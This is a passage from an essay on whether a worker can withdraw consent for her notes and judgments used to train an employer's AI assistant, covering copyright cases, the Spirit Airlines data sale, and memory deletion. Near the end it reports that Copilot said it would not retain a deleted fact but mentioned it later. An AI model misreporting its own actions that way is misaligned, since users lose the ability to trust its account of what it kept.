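She may not own the notes either. Under US law, something an employee writes as part of the job is a *work made for hire*, and the employer counts as its author unless both sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. The insurer would then own the copyright from the moment Mara typed the note, and she would have no license to revoke. In the ROSS case, the editors made the choices that earned protection, but Thomson Reuters owned the copyright and brought the lawsuit. Freelancers usually own what they write at first, but the companies that hire them often require them to sign the copyright over.

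To see how far copyright could help a contributor, suppose Mara wrote her notes as an independent consultant, kept the copyright, and licensed them to the insurer for training.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

If the assistant has to incorporate some of Mara's expression for copyright to apply to it, we need to know whether a model's weights can contain expression. Courts in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

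The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI trained partly on photographs from Getty Images, a picture agency. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim of *secondary infringement*, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy." Getty conceded that the model stores no copies of its photographs. It argued that the model was still an infringing copy because making it required using infringing copies (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

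Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and she described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). She gave Getty permission to appeal, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, whether a model infringes could depend more on how it was made than on what it contains.

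That rule would help Mara less than it seems, even though the assistant would not be exactly what it is without her. Getty's theory depends on copies that the developer had no right to make. The insurer had Mara's permission when it copied her notes for training, and withdrawing that permission later doesn't make those copies infringing.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would supply the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they learned from the whole training set, and that users were responsible for the answers. The court found that the lyrics were too long and specific for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance. It concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that fixing them in the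 weights was a reproduction under German law, even though nobody could identify which weights held a given verse.

The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young." Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the test as whether the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the order requires Suno to stop storing the songs "as parameters or other data structures inside the model."

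European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that this exception does not cover songs that a model has memorized. The ruling is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The Freelance says the second Munich ruling directly contradicts the one in London. The two courts do describe models differently, but much of the conflict comes from the parties' positions and the law each court applied. Getty had conceded the point that GEMA set out to prove. The English judge interpreted a rule about dealing in copies, while the Munich court applied a right against reproduction in any form.

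The works also differed in how often they appear in training data. A famous lyric appears many times because thousands of websites repeat it, but a given stock photograph may appear only once. When researchers led by Nicholas Carlini tried in 2023 to extract training images from Stable Diffusion, they concentrated on the 350,000 most duplicated images and recovered near-copies of only about a hundred. If one of those near-copies had been in evidence, an English judge might have found that the model stored the original image.

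Both courts also asked whether the model contained the work. Neither held that a model infringes simply because it learned from someone. Fine-tuning may have gone over Mara's 200 notes several times, so the assistant could well have memorized her sentence about water stains. If it produces that sentence whenever a claim mentions a ceiling, the Munich approach would give Mara a copyright claim over the copy in the weights.

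The company could meet that claim by making the assistant forget the sentence. The assistant might still reach the same conclusion in other words, as the experiment on unlearning differently worded answers suggests. That would fail the standard of retrain equivalence but satisfy copyright law, which does not protect the conclusion.

### What American courts have decided

In the United States, a copy doesn't infringe if making it was *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. A use counts in the user's favor if it is *transformative*, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Most American litigation over AI training has focused on this defense, so it has settled less than one might expect about the legal status of models.

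The clearest statement on derivative works came early in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors sued Meta over its Llama models. They argued that the models were themselves infringing derivative works because the models could not function without the expressive information extracted from their books. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria called this theory "nonsensical" because nobody could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. Getty later made nearly the same argument in London, and it failed for nearly the same reason.

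That ruling doesn't settle the question, because the authors had not alleged in detail that the models retained their text. In 2024 another California judge, William Orrick, let a group of artists proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures. He decided only that the claim was plausible enough to investigate.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that using books to train the Claude models was highly transformative and a fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. The plaintiffs contended that each finished model retained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it. He still found the training fair, though the plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. So even if a model does contain copies, an American court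 may find that the developer needed no permission to make them.

This makes it harder to use copyright to enforce a withdrawal. If the insurer could lawfully have trained on Mara's notes without a license, revoking the license removes a permission the insurer never needed under copyright law. She still has any promises the insurer made to her and the moral claim set out earlier.

Chhabria decided *Kadrey* two days after *Bartz*. Meta won on fair use because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books, and the ruling applied only to them. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, since a model can flood a market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. The ruling did not revisit whether the model was a derivative work. In an expert's tests, Llama produced no more than about 50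 words of any of the authors' books.

The harm that Chhabria described resembles what a worker fears from an AI trained on their work. But when courts assess fair use, they consider harm to the market for the work itself, and there is no market for case notes about burst pipes. If the assistant takes Mara's job, it harms her livelihood but not the market for anything she wrote.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against the developer in the ROSS case. ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes that the memo writers had copied closely when writing the questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that this wasn't fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with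 Westlaw. According to TechSpot, the court found the training "minimally transformative at best."

The court did not decide whether ROSS's trained system was a copy or a derivative work, because it had agreed to consider only whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use of them was fair. It also noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, since it returned passages from existing opinions rather than writing new text. Even so, lawyers expect the ruling to come up in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

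The passages labeled "great" were most often those that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. ROSS's system therefore learned to recognize a good answer partly from the editors' decisions about which passage supports which point, much as a reward model learns from Mara's comparisons. The court protected the editors' wording but did not have to decide whether anyone could own the pairings. Under section 102(b), probably nobody would own the resulting ability to spot a relevant passage.

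The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and the courts, took a middle position in a 2025 report. In its view, whether a model's weights involve the rights to copy and adapt a work depends on whether the model has memorized a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. The same model could therefore be a copy of one book and not of another. On this view, the assistant might contain copies of a few of Mara's notes but would not be a derivative work of the other notes or of any of her comparisons.

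### When an author ends a grant

Copyright law rarely treats a model as a derivative work, but it has rules for what happens to derivative works when permission ends. Under section 203 of the Copyright Act, authors can end a license or transfer they have granted, normally after 35 years, even if they promised not to. They must give between two and ten years' notice. If Mara signed a license in 2026, it could end under this section in 2061 at the earliest. The right does not apply to works made for hire.

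Congress adopted the rule partly because authors have to bargain before anyone can know what a work is worth. That is close to Dougherty's first reason for making consent revocable, and it applies to Mara too.

Under an exception in Section 203, someone who made a derivative work under the grant before it ended may keep using that work under the grant's terms, but may not make new derivative works. A studio can keep showing a film based on a novel after the novelist ends the license, but it can't film a remake.

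Applied to Mara by analogy, the rule would let the insurer keep running the assistant and any smaller model it had already trained. The insurer could not train a successor on her notes, or train a new model on the old assistant's answers, because that model would also be a new work made from her notes. Applying the rule would require only dates and a record of which model came from which, so nobody would have to measure how much of the assistant's behavior was due to her.

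The words "under the terms of the grant" also mean that the conditions of the old license still apply. In *Mills Music v. Snyder* (1985), the Supreme Court considered old recordings of the song "Who's Sorry Now" after the composer's family had ended the music publisher's rights. The Court held that the old agreement still determined how royalties from those recordings should be divided. If Mara's license had required a monthly fee, the insurer would have to keep paying her for as long as it ran the assistant. It also couldn't start using the assistant for purposes the license had not covered, such as pricing policies.

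The hardest part is telling whether the company is using the old assistant or making a new one. A film shows the same scenes each time, while the assistant writes new letters about claims that Mara never saw. If each letter counted as a new derivative work, the exception would be worthless to the company. It seems more natural to treat the assistant as what the company made under the grant, and answering claims as its intended use.

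Updates are a harder case. Correcting the date format in the assistant's letters seems to leave the same model in use, just as cleaning a scratched print leaves the same film. Training it for months on new claims seems more like reshooting half the scenes, which makes a different film. If the exception covered that too, a company could avoid the rule forever by updating its model instead of replacing it.

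The exception also doesn't protect everything made from a work. In *Woods v. Bourne* (1995), a music publisher wanted to keep collecting royalties on its piano arrangement of "When the Red, Red, Robin Comes Bob-, Bob-, Bobbin' Along." A federal appeals court held that the arrangement added too little to count as a derivative work, so the publisher's right to it ended with the grant. By the same reasoning, the insurer would have to stop using a skill file that only rearranges Mara's notes, but the assistant contains a great deal that didn't come from her.

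The best argument for the exception is that it protects other people's contributions. A film contains the work of its director, actors and crew, and without the exception the novelist could withdraw all of it from circulation. Similarly, nineteen other reviewers contributed to the assistant and have not withdrawn. The exception also burdens Mara less than it burdens the novelist. A studio can show a film for decades, but an insurer will probably replace its assistant within a few years, and the replacement would have to be trained without her judgments.

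But authors must wait 35 years before they can end a grant, and the exception is part of a compromise between them and their publishers. Mara could end her license at any time, so the insurer accepted more risk than a studio does and has a weaker claim to continue as before.

### *Stewart v. Abend*

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case where no such exception applied. In 1945 the writer Cornell Woolrich sold the film rights to six stories for $9,250. One of them became Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window*. Copyright then lasted 28 years and could be renewed for a second term, and Woolrich promised to renew and to give the filmmakers the rights for that term too. He died in 1968, before he could renew. His executor renewed the copyright and sold the film rights to Sheldon Abend, a literary agent, who sued when the film's owners re-released it in the 1980s.

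In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the Court held, six to three, that the film's owners had infringed the copyright in Woolrich's story. They owned what they had added to the story, but showing the film also used Woolrich's plot and characters, and their permission to use those had lapsed with the first copyright term. The owners cited the exception for terminated grants. The Court thought the exception, if anything, supported Abend, because Congress would have had little reason to write it if the right to use a derivative work always survived the end of the permission.

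The film's owners also argued that the ruling would keep valuable works from the public. The Court answered that copyright gives authors the right to withhold their work. The lower court had also ruled for Abend, but it thought banning the film would be unjust because so much of its success was due to other people. It suggested giving Abend money instead.

The argument from continuing use is closer to *Stewart v. Abend* than to section 203. The lower court's remedy in that case resembles what the insurer might owe Mara if it kept the assistant running for the claimants' sake.

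However, the ruling gives Mara no legal claim to the assistant as a whole. *Rear Window* visibly uses Woolrich's plot, but the letters the assistant sends to claimants usually contain nothing that Mara wrote.

### Paying to withdraw

Article L121-4 of the French Intellectual Property Code lets authors who change their minds withdraw or revise a work, even after they have transferred the rights and the publisher has released it. The publisher need not be at fault, but authors must first compensate it for the loss. If they later decide to publish the work, they must offer it to the same publisher first, on the original terms.

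The right protects an author's relationship to the work, not their income. In 1991 France's highest civil court ruled against a cartoonist who had invoked it over pay. Germany has a narrower version, which an author can use if the work no longer reflects their convictions and they can't reasonably be expected to accept its continued use. Mara might qualify if she had come to believe that her notes were unfair to late claimants, but not if she merely wanted a share of the insurer's savings.

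In both countries, the person who withdraws pays. This reverses the fifth level of honoring, under which the company compensates the contributor. The rule is reasonable for a novelist whose publisher has just printed 10,000 copies, because the publisher paid for rights the novelist had sold outright. It makes less sense when the permission was revocable from the start. If Mara had to pay for retraining the assistant, she could not afford to use her right to withdraw.

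Software authors in France do not have this right unless their contract grants it. This is probably because programs often become part of other programs, and businesses may come to depend on them. Those reasons would apply at least as strongly to a model. But Mara's notes are ordinary text, so the exclusion for software would not prevent her from withdrawing the notes themselves.

### When can someone revoke a license?

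Mara can end her license long before 2061 if its terms allow her to. In the United States, an owner who lets someone use a work and asks for nothing in return can usually revoke that permission at any time. A paid license is a contract, and the owner can revoke it only as the contract provides. In *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008), a programmer wrote custom software for a company that paid him about $2 million. When the relationship ended, he told the company to stop using the programs. The court found that his conduct had given the company an unlimited license, and that he could not revoke it because the company had paid.

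Licenses with no stated duration cause more trouble. In 1993 one federal appeals court treated section 203 as setting a minimum term, so a photographer could not end such a license at will during its first 35 years. In 1999 two other appeals courts disagreed, reasoning that Congress had meant to give authors an additional way to end a license, not to prevent them from ending it sooner. A contributor who signs a form that omits the duration might therefore be able to end the license at will in Chicago but have to wait decades in Los Angeles.

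Many open licenses are irrevocable, which avoids the question. Someone who has released an essay under a current Creative Commons license can stop offering it, but people who already have it may keep using it on the same terms. The opt-out for The Stack therefore gave many programmers a way to withdraw their code that their own licenses did not.

Mara's form let her withdraw at any time, so she can revoke her license even though the insurer paid her. The insurer must then stop copying her notes into training sets and into the assistant's prompts. But copyright doesn't restrict running a model that contains none of her expression, so the insurer needs no license for that. To prevent it, she would have to rely on a separate promise from the insurer to stop using models trained on her work once she withdraws.

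Companies can promise more than copyright requires, although some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that come too close to duplicating copyright law. Such a promise binds only the company that made it. If the insurer sells the assistant to another firm, the promise to Mara will bind the buyer only if the insurer made the buyer accept the same term.

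## What happens once the judgment is part of an organization's memory?

Suppose the insurer deletes Mara's notes and comparisons, trains a new assistant without them, and destroys the old one. The insurer will still treat late claims partly as she would, because her decisions also shaped its precedents, forms and staff. Barbara Levitt and James March, who studied how organizations learn, observed in 1988 that routines can outlast the people who carry them out.

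### One late claim

Three years ago, a woman reported storm damage to her roof four months after the storm. Her policy required prompt notice, and most reviewers would have denied the claim. Mara called her twice, a week apart, and asked dull questions like where she had bought the tarpaulin and who had held the ladder. Her answers matched, including one that made her look careless, so Mara paid her $6,400 and wrote a note explaining why.

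Withdrawal can reach the note, except for the original in the claim file.

Withdrawing her consent to AI training doesn't undo the payment Mara made. She made it on the company's behalf, as part of her job, and her consent had nothing to do with it. The claimant has also spent the money on her roof. Even a sincere change of mind doesn't undo a decision made on an institution's behalf. In 1986 Justice Lewis Powell joined the five-to-four majority in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. He said after retiring that he had probably made a mistake, but the ruling stood until the Court overruled it in 2003.

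The note then became a precedent. A colleague with a late hail claim found it and made two decisions of his own, and another reviewer followed his example. The company can stop pointing reviewers to Mara's note, but her colleagues agreed with her approach after thinking about their own cases, so those decisions are theirs.

After a dozen such claims, a manager added a line to the late-claims checklist telling reviewers to call twice and compare the answers. The company could delete that line in a minute. Whether it owes Mara that deletion depends on where the manager got the idea. If the manager got it from watching reviewers work, it came from Mara's ordinary job, and she never gave a separate permission that she could now withdraw. If the manager copied it from her skill file, which she supplied on revocable terms, she has a reasonable claim to have it removed. The manager may not remember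 which it was, so the company should have recorded the source when it changed the checklist.

New reviewers now practice on the roof claim, with the woman's name changed. Even if the company retires the exercise, it can't take back what forty trainees learned from it. The company has also paid other late claimants on the same basis and told a regulator that it calls them twice. If it dropped the calls because Mara had withdrawn her consent, the next claimant could fairly complain of being treated worse than the last one.

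The checklist and the colleagues' later decisions will probably be in the training data for the next assistant, which may learn to recommend two calls without using anything Mara wrote. She can't object to what it learns from her colleagues' own decisions, though she could object if the company had copied her skill file into the handbook just before deleting it.

### The sale of Spirit Airlines' data

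A company can also sell its memory. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its internal data with a $10 million bid. Federal bankruptcy judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the data contains an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, which Google intends to use to train AI models. Willing (2026) explains in *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* that such data is valuable because it shows how people inside a company collaborate, make decisions and finish their work, which little of the public internet does.

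The original list of assets also included 175,658 employee records, 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union that represented Spirit's cabin crews, objected that the agreement protected customers much better than employees, but it did not try to stop the sale. The union wrote in its filing that "the flight attendants' interest is in confidentiality" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*).

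The union largely got what it asked for. Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. It also accepted a stricter process for removing identifying details from the rest. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the August plan, Google would have approved or chosen the firm doing this work, paid for it, and commented on the process. Under the new terms, an independent agent chosen in consultation with the unions will review the result. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) adds that Google must keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment, and not try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that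 other unions did the same.

Spirit and Google negotiated the original terms, and a privacy ombudsman examined what would happen to passengers' data. The flight attendants' union had a say because its members and staff found the plan "buried" in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Nobody seems to have asked the employees individually, although some of the records go back to 1986. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that employees could not have imagined this use of their data when they accepted their jobs. Unlike Mara, Spirit's workers never gave consent that they could later withdraw.

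Removing employees' names protects their privacy but does much less to keep a model from learning their judgment. Imagine a crew scheduler at Spirit who was unusually good at deciding which flights to cancel in a storm. Her messages explain that one crew will run out of legal working hours by midnight, so the early flight should wait and the late one should go. If someone replaces her name with "employee 4471," readers may not be able to tell who she was, but a model can learn just as much from her messages about canceling flights.

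The August agreement required the cleaned data to keep its "referential integrity," meaning that records linked before the cleaning must still match afterward. If the scheduler has the same code in every message and calendar entry, a developer can follow her decisions over several years. This makes the data more useful for training but also makes her easier to identify. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that when such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, someone always finds a way to connect the data points.

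De-identification also makes a later withdrawal harder. If the scheduler asked Google next year to stop using her messages, Google would have no proper way to find them, because it promised not to try to identify her. Terms like these wouldn't help Mara either. Her comparisons already lack her name when they enter training, so her employer could meet all of the union's conditions without changing the assistant.

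Lawmakers in Washington State are promoting a bill that would go further. The Worker Data Privacy Act would prohibit sales of work records, even de-identified ones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers can treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs." Supporters also want to stop employers from using such data to train their own models.

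If de-identification worked, privacy alone would give little reason to ban these sales. The bill makes more sense as a way to give workers some control over what others make from their work. It would also reduce an employer's incentive to hoard messages in case they become valuable, a concern that EPIC, the privacy group where Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji work, raised in the Spirit case. The bill may not pass. More than 20 states have adopted privacy laws modeled on a 2019 Washington bill, but Washington had not passed one by August 2026 (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*).

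### Refusing in advance

Some workers are trying to keep their judgment from entering the company's memory. In China, major technology companies have asked some departing employees to build AI versions of themselves as part of the handover, according to Digital Watch's *AI-powered employee replicas challenge existing labour norms*. The skill-file generator *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* made the idea famous in the spring of 2026. Its creator, Zhou Tianyi, was uncomfortable when people began using it to replace colleagues, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026).

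Within a week of that tool going viral, someone released another called "anti-distillation." An employee gives it a document the company has asked for, and it produces a professional-looking version with the real insights removed. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes what replaces them as "correct but useless nonsense." The employee keeps the original. The tool attracted over four million views, though that doesn't show how many people used it on their employers. A related tool helps workers identify the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment, so they can withhold those and hand over only standard procedures.

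Deng, who made the anti-distillation tool, objects to companies that turn people into skill files, take away their jobs, and keep using the files forever without paying the workers. This complaint concerns what happens after the handover, when a worker has little power left because the company may already have copied the file, trained a model on it and changed its procedures. Before the handover, the company can't use what the worker hasn't told it.

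Obscuring a document differs from openly refusing to write it, though, because the company doesn't know that it lacks the information. If Mara had filled her file with useless advice, a junior reviewer might have relied on it and denied a claim that she would have paid. Colleagues also need to know which claims are open and what Mara has promised to whom, so an employer can reasonably expect some handover, but it has a much weaker case for demanding a working imitation of her.

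But a worker who openly refuses may lose their job or their reference, and then the company can't treat a completed file as freely given. Secretly withholding their methods may be the only way they can safely refuse. A company that wants honest files should let people say no without a penalty and ask them close to the time of use. An earlier Washington bill, *Substitute Senate Bill 6299* (Washington State Legislature, 2024), took this approach to replicas of an employee's voice or likeness. It would have required explicit consent to a specific use within the 30 days before that use, and consent given at the time of hiring would not have counted.

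A person's name is much easier to take back than their judgment. In 2025 the writing software Grammarly introduced Expert Review, which gave users AI feedback "inspired by" people such as Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of the people it listed appear to have been asked for permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). On March 11, 2026, after a week of criticism, Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced it was disabling the feature. The same day, the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action over the use of people's names. Superhuman apologized for the feature but says the legal claims have no merit.

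Grammarly could end this use at once because the names were in a feature that it controlled. The feature drew on other companies' language models, and switching it off did not remove anything those models had learned about how to report a story from Angwin's articles. The insurer could take Mara's name off her skill file right away, and should, but her method would remain in the file.

### What people may carry in their heads

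Courts have long had to decide what people may use from memory, usually when an employer wants to stop a former employee from using what they learned. An employer can protect a *trade secret*, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. But the employer can't stop someone from using the general skill and knowledge they gained on the job, even if it paid for their training.

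In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the sales manager of an English company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans left to start a rival business, and several colleagues joined him. The Court of Appeal held that they could use what they knew about the company's customers, routes and prices, because it was not secret enough to be protected once they had left. But a trade secret doesn't become part of an employee's general skill just because the employee has memorized it. In 1999 the Washington Supreme Court ruled, in a case about insurance agents who had moved to a competitor, that a memorized client list deserves the same protection as a written one.

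Mara's wariness of tidy paperwork is clearly a skill, so she can take it to another insurer. Her colleagues can also keep using what they learned from her, wherever they work. The law gives a worker little help if she wants a former employer to stop using her skill. The employer usually owns her notes as work made for hire, and a way of judging that she shared freely with the whole office is very unlikely to qualify as her trade secret.

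Some contracts between companies include a *residuals clause*, which lets people who have seen the other company's confidential information use whatever they retain in their unaided memory, often on the condition that they didn't memorize it on purpose. Engineers then don't have to trace the origin of every idea they have. The other company can accept this because people forget most of the details. A model, however, might retain Mara's notes word for word, and it isn't clear what "unaided memory" would mean for a system that can also search a database. Companies that sign these clauses now should state whether they apply to AI.

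Under the *inevitable disclosure* doctrine, some American courts have instead assumed that people can't help using what they know. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks took a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for several months. It reasoned that he would rely on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information." California's courts reject the doctrine because it restricts people's freedom to change jobs. Under a 2016 federal law, judges can't limit someone's new employment merely because of what they know.

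Even in *PepsiCo*, the court didn't order Redmond to forget anything. It kept him away from decisions where his knowledge would matter until the plans had gone out of date.

### Can people disregard what they know?

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested the assumption behind that order in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). They asked judges to decide short written cases and showed some of them information that the law required them to ignore. In one case, about a man injured in an accident, some judges learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million during settlement talks. They awarded him about $2.2 million on average, while judges who hadn't seen the demand awarded about $800,000. In another case, a man was accused of rape, and some judges learned about the woman's sexual history. Of those who ruled this evidence inadmissible, 20 percent convicted him, compared with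 49 percent of judges who never saw it.

The judges could disregard some information. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a summary of the study, describes a case in which the police had obtained a statement unlawfully. Of the judges who hadn't seen the statement, 17.7 percent convicted the defendant, compared with 20.7 percent of those who had seen it and had to ignore it. The difference was not statistically significant. Judges often have to exclude unlawful confessions, so practice may have helped, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

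Jurors also have trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence when a judge tells them to. In 2006 the psychologist Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence still had a small but reliable effect on verdicts. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* notes that for evidence favoring the prosecution, the instruction worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally. The article suggests that people resist being told what not to think about, and that jurors may already have worked the evidence into a story.

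Mara's withdrawal gives her colleagues a similar kind of reason. She no longer permits the use of her method, but her withdrawal isn't evidence about whether the method is accurate.

People can keep using information even after they learn it is false. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke or the explosions. They relied on the paint and gas much less when the reports also pointed to another cause, such as arson.

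Corrections usually remove most of the effect of a false claim, but not quite all of it. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, covering 32 studies with 6,527 participants, compared people who had read misinformation and a correction with people who had read neither. It found a small remaining effect, with an average correlation of −0.05.

These experiments probably understate how hard it would be for Mara's colleagues to disregard her influence. The participants knew exactly which statement to ignore and had read it only minutes earlier. Her colleagues absorbed a way of reading claims over several years, and few of them could say which parts came from her. The warehouse experiment suggests that if the insurer wanted them to stop using her method, it should teach them another one instead of telling them to forget hers. But that would mean retraining people who are entitled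 to their own skills and never needed her permission to use them.

### Should an AI be held to a stricter standard?

It may be fair to expect the assistant to forget what Mara taught it, even if nobody expects that of her colleagues. One argument is that we excuse people partly because they can't forget on command, whereas the insurer can delete an adapter, retrain a model or switch one off. Unlike the assistant, a colleague also has a claim to their own mind, as the violin maker's apprentice does.

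Scale also matters, because Mara may have been happy to teach the person at the next desk without wanting to set policy for the whole industry. A colleague who learned from her might handle fifteen claims a day and will eventually retire. The assistant can handle thousands a day, and the insurer can copy it to every branch overnight or sell it to a competitor.

However, being able to edit something doesn't by itself create a duty to edit it. The insurer can edit its checklist far more easily than its assistant, yet if the line about two calls came from the reviewers' ordinary practice, Mara has no right to have it removed. Editing a model is also less reliable than this argument assumes, so the insurer may have to retrain the assistant or stop using it. Either option places part of the burden on claimants and on the reviewers who still want their work used.

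Scale isn't unique to AI either. A textbook can teach one doctor's methods to a hundred thousand students, and none of them has to forget those methods if the doctor has second thoughts. But the publisher has to stop printing the book when its license ends. The insurer resembles the publisher more than the students, so the comparison supports at least a rule against making new copies of the assistant after Mara withdraws her consent.

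A rule that applied withdrawal only to software could also be easy to exploit. In the study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the AI assistant seems to have passed skilled workers' methods on to novices. Under such a rule, the insurer could have the old assistant train its staff for a month, switch it off, and then train a new assistant on what the staff did next. Each worker would have learned legitimately, but the company would have used them to get around Mara's withdrawal.

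The best justification for a stricter standard is how the assistant learned. Mara's colleagues needed no permission to pick up her methods, but the assistant learned from comparisons that the insurer accepted on terms that let her withdraw. If the insurer had hired a person to study those comparisons on the same terms and Mara then withdrew, that person's memory would still be their own, but the insurer would have to stop assigning them work that depended on what they had learned from her. The insurer owes Mara at least as much when it has trained a model that it owns.

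## What should an assistant do when a source's consent has been revoked?

Suppose Mara's withdrawal takes effect while the assistant is halfway through a claim. Her notes are still in a database it searches, half of a draft letter is based on one of them, and her comparisons changed its weights months ago. The assistant can do something about the database and the letter, but very little about the weights.

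| Where Mara's material is | What the assistant can know | What it can do | What only the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document or memory it can look up | Whether the item carries her name or a revocation mark | Leave the item unread and uncited | Delete the item, its copies and its index entries |
| Conclusions in the current task | What it has read, and any reasons it recorded | Drop or redo those conclusions | Restart the task without the note, or correct a letter it has sent |
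| The weights | Almost nothing about whose examples shaped a decision | Admit this, and decline to imitate her | Retrain the model, remove an adapter, or retire the model |

### Material the assistant can look up

The surest way to keep an assistant from using a note is to have ordinary software remove it from the search results before the assistant sees them. Many systems rely on the assistant to act on a request to forget, and this works badly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, and a model that kept the whole conversation in view, on 50 long conversations in which a simulated user made 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to lose the information, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed on more than 1.5 percent of the requests, and most passed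 on none.

That standard is strict, but the systems also failed in basic ways. One could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget next to the information. Another deleted facts that the user hadn't asked it to forget, including the user's street address. Even when a system reported that it had deleted something, a suitable prompt could usually extract it.

Information also survives in whatever the assistant wrote while it could see the original. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the fact, but mentioned it in a later answer because it was still in the chat history. In another example, a user deletes the messages stating that they live in Paris, but later answers still let a reader work out the city. Ohrimenko proposes recording which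 messages the model had in view when it wrote each answer. Deleting a message would then also delete every answer written with that message in view, every answer written with those answers in view, and so on.

This suits a secret, since any of those answers might reveal it. In Mara's case, it would delete too much, because the assistant may have had her note in view while it copied the deductible from the policy.

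### Conclusions with more than one support

AI research offers a more selective method, the *truth maintenance system*, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. This program records the reasons for each of its conclusions and the premises each reason needs. It keeps a conclusion as long as at least one reason for it has all its premises in place. When someone retracts a premise, the program cancels every reason that used it and drops any conclusion left without a reason. It then cancels the reasons that relied on those conclusions, and continues until nothing changes. If two conclusions have only each other as reasons, it drops both.

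Johan de Kleer's version, from 1986, traces every conclusion back to its original premises in advance. It labels a conclusion $a$ with the smallest sets of premises that are each enough to establish it, $L(a) = \{S_1, \dots, S_m\}$. If someone withdraws a set of premises $D$, the conclusion survives exactly when one of its sets contains nothing from $D$:

$$S_i \cap D = \varnothing \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

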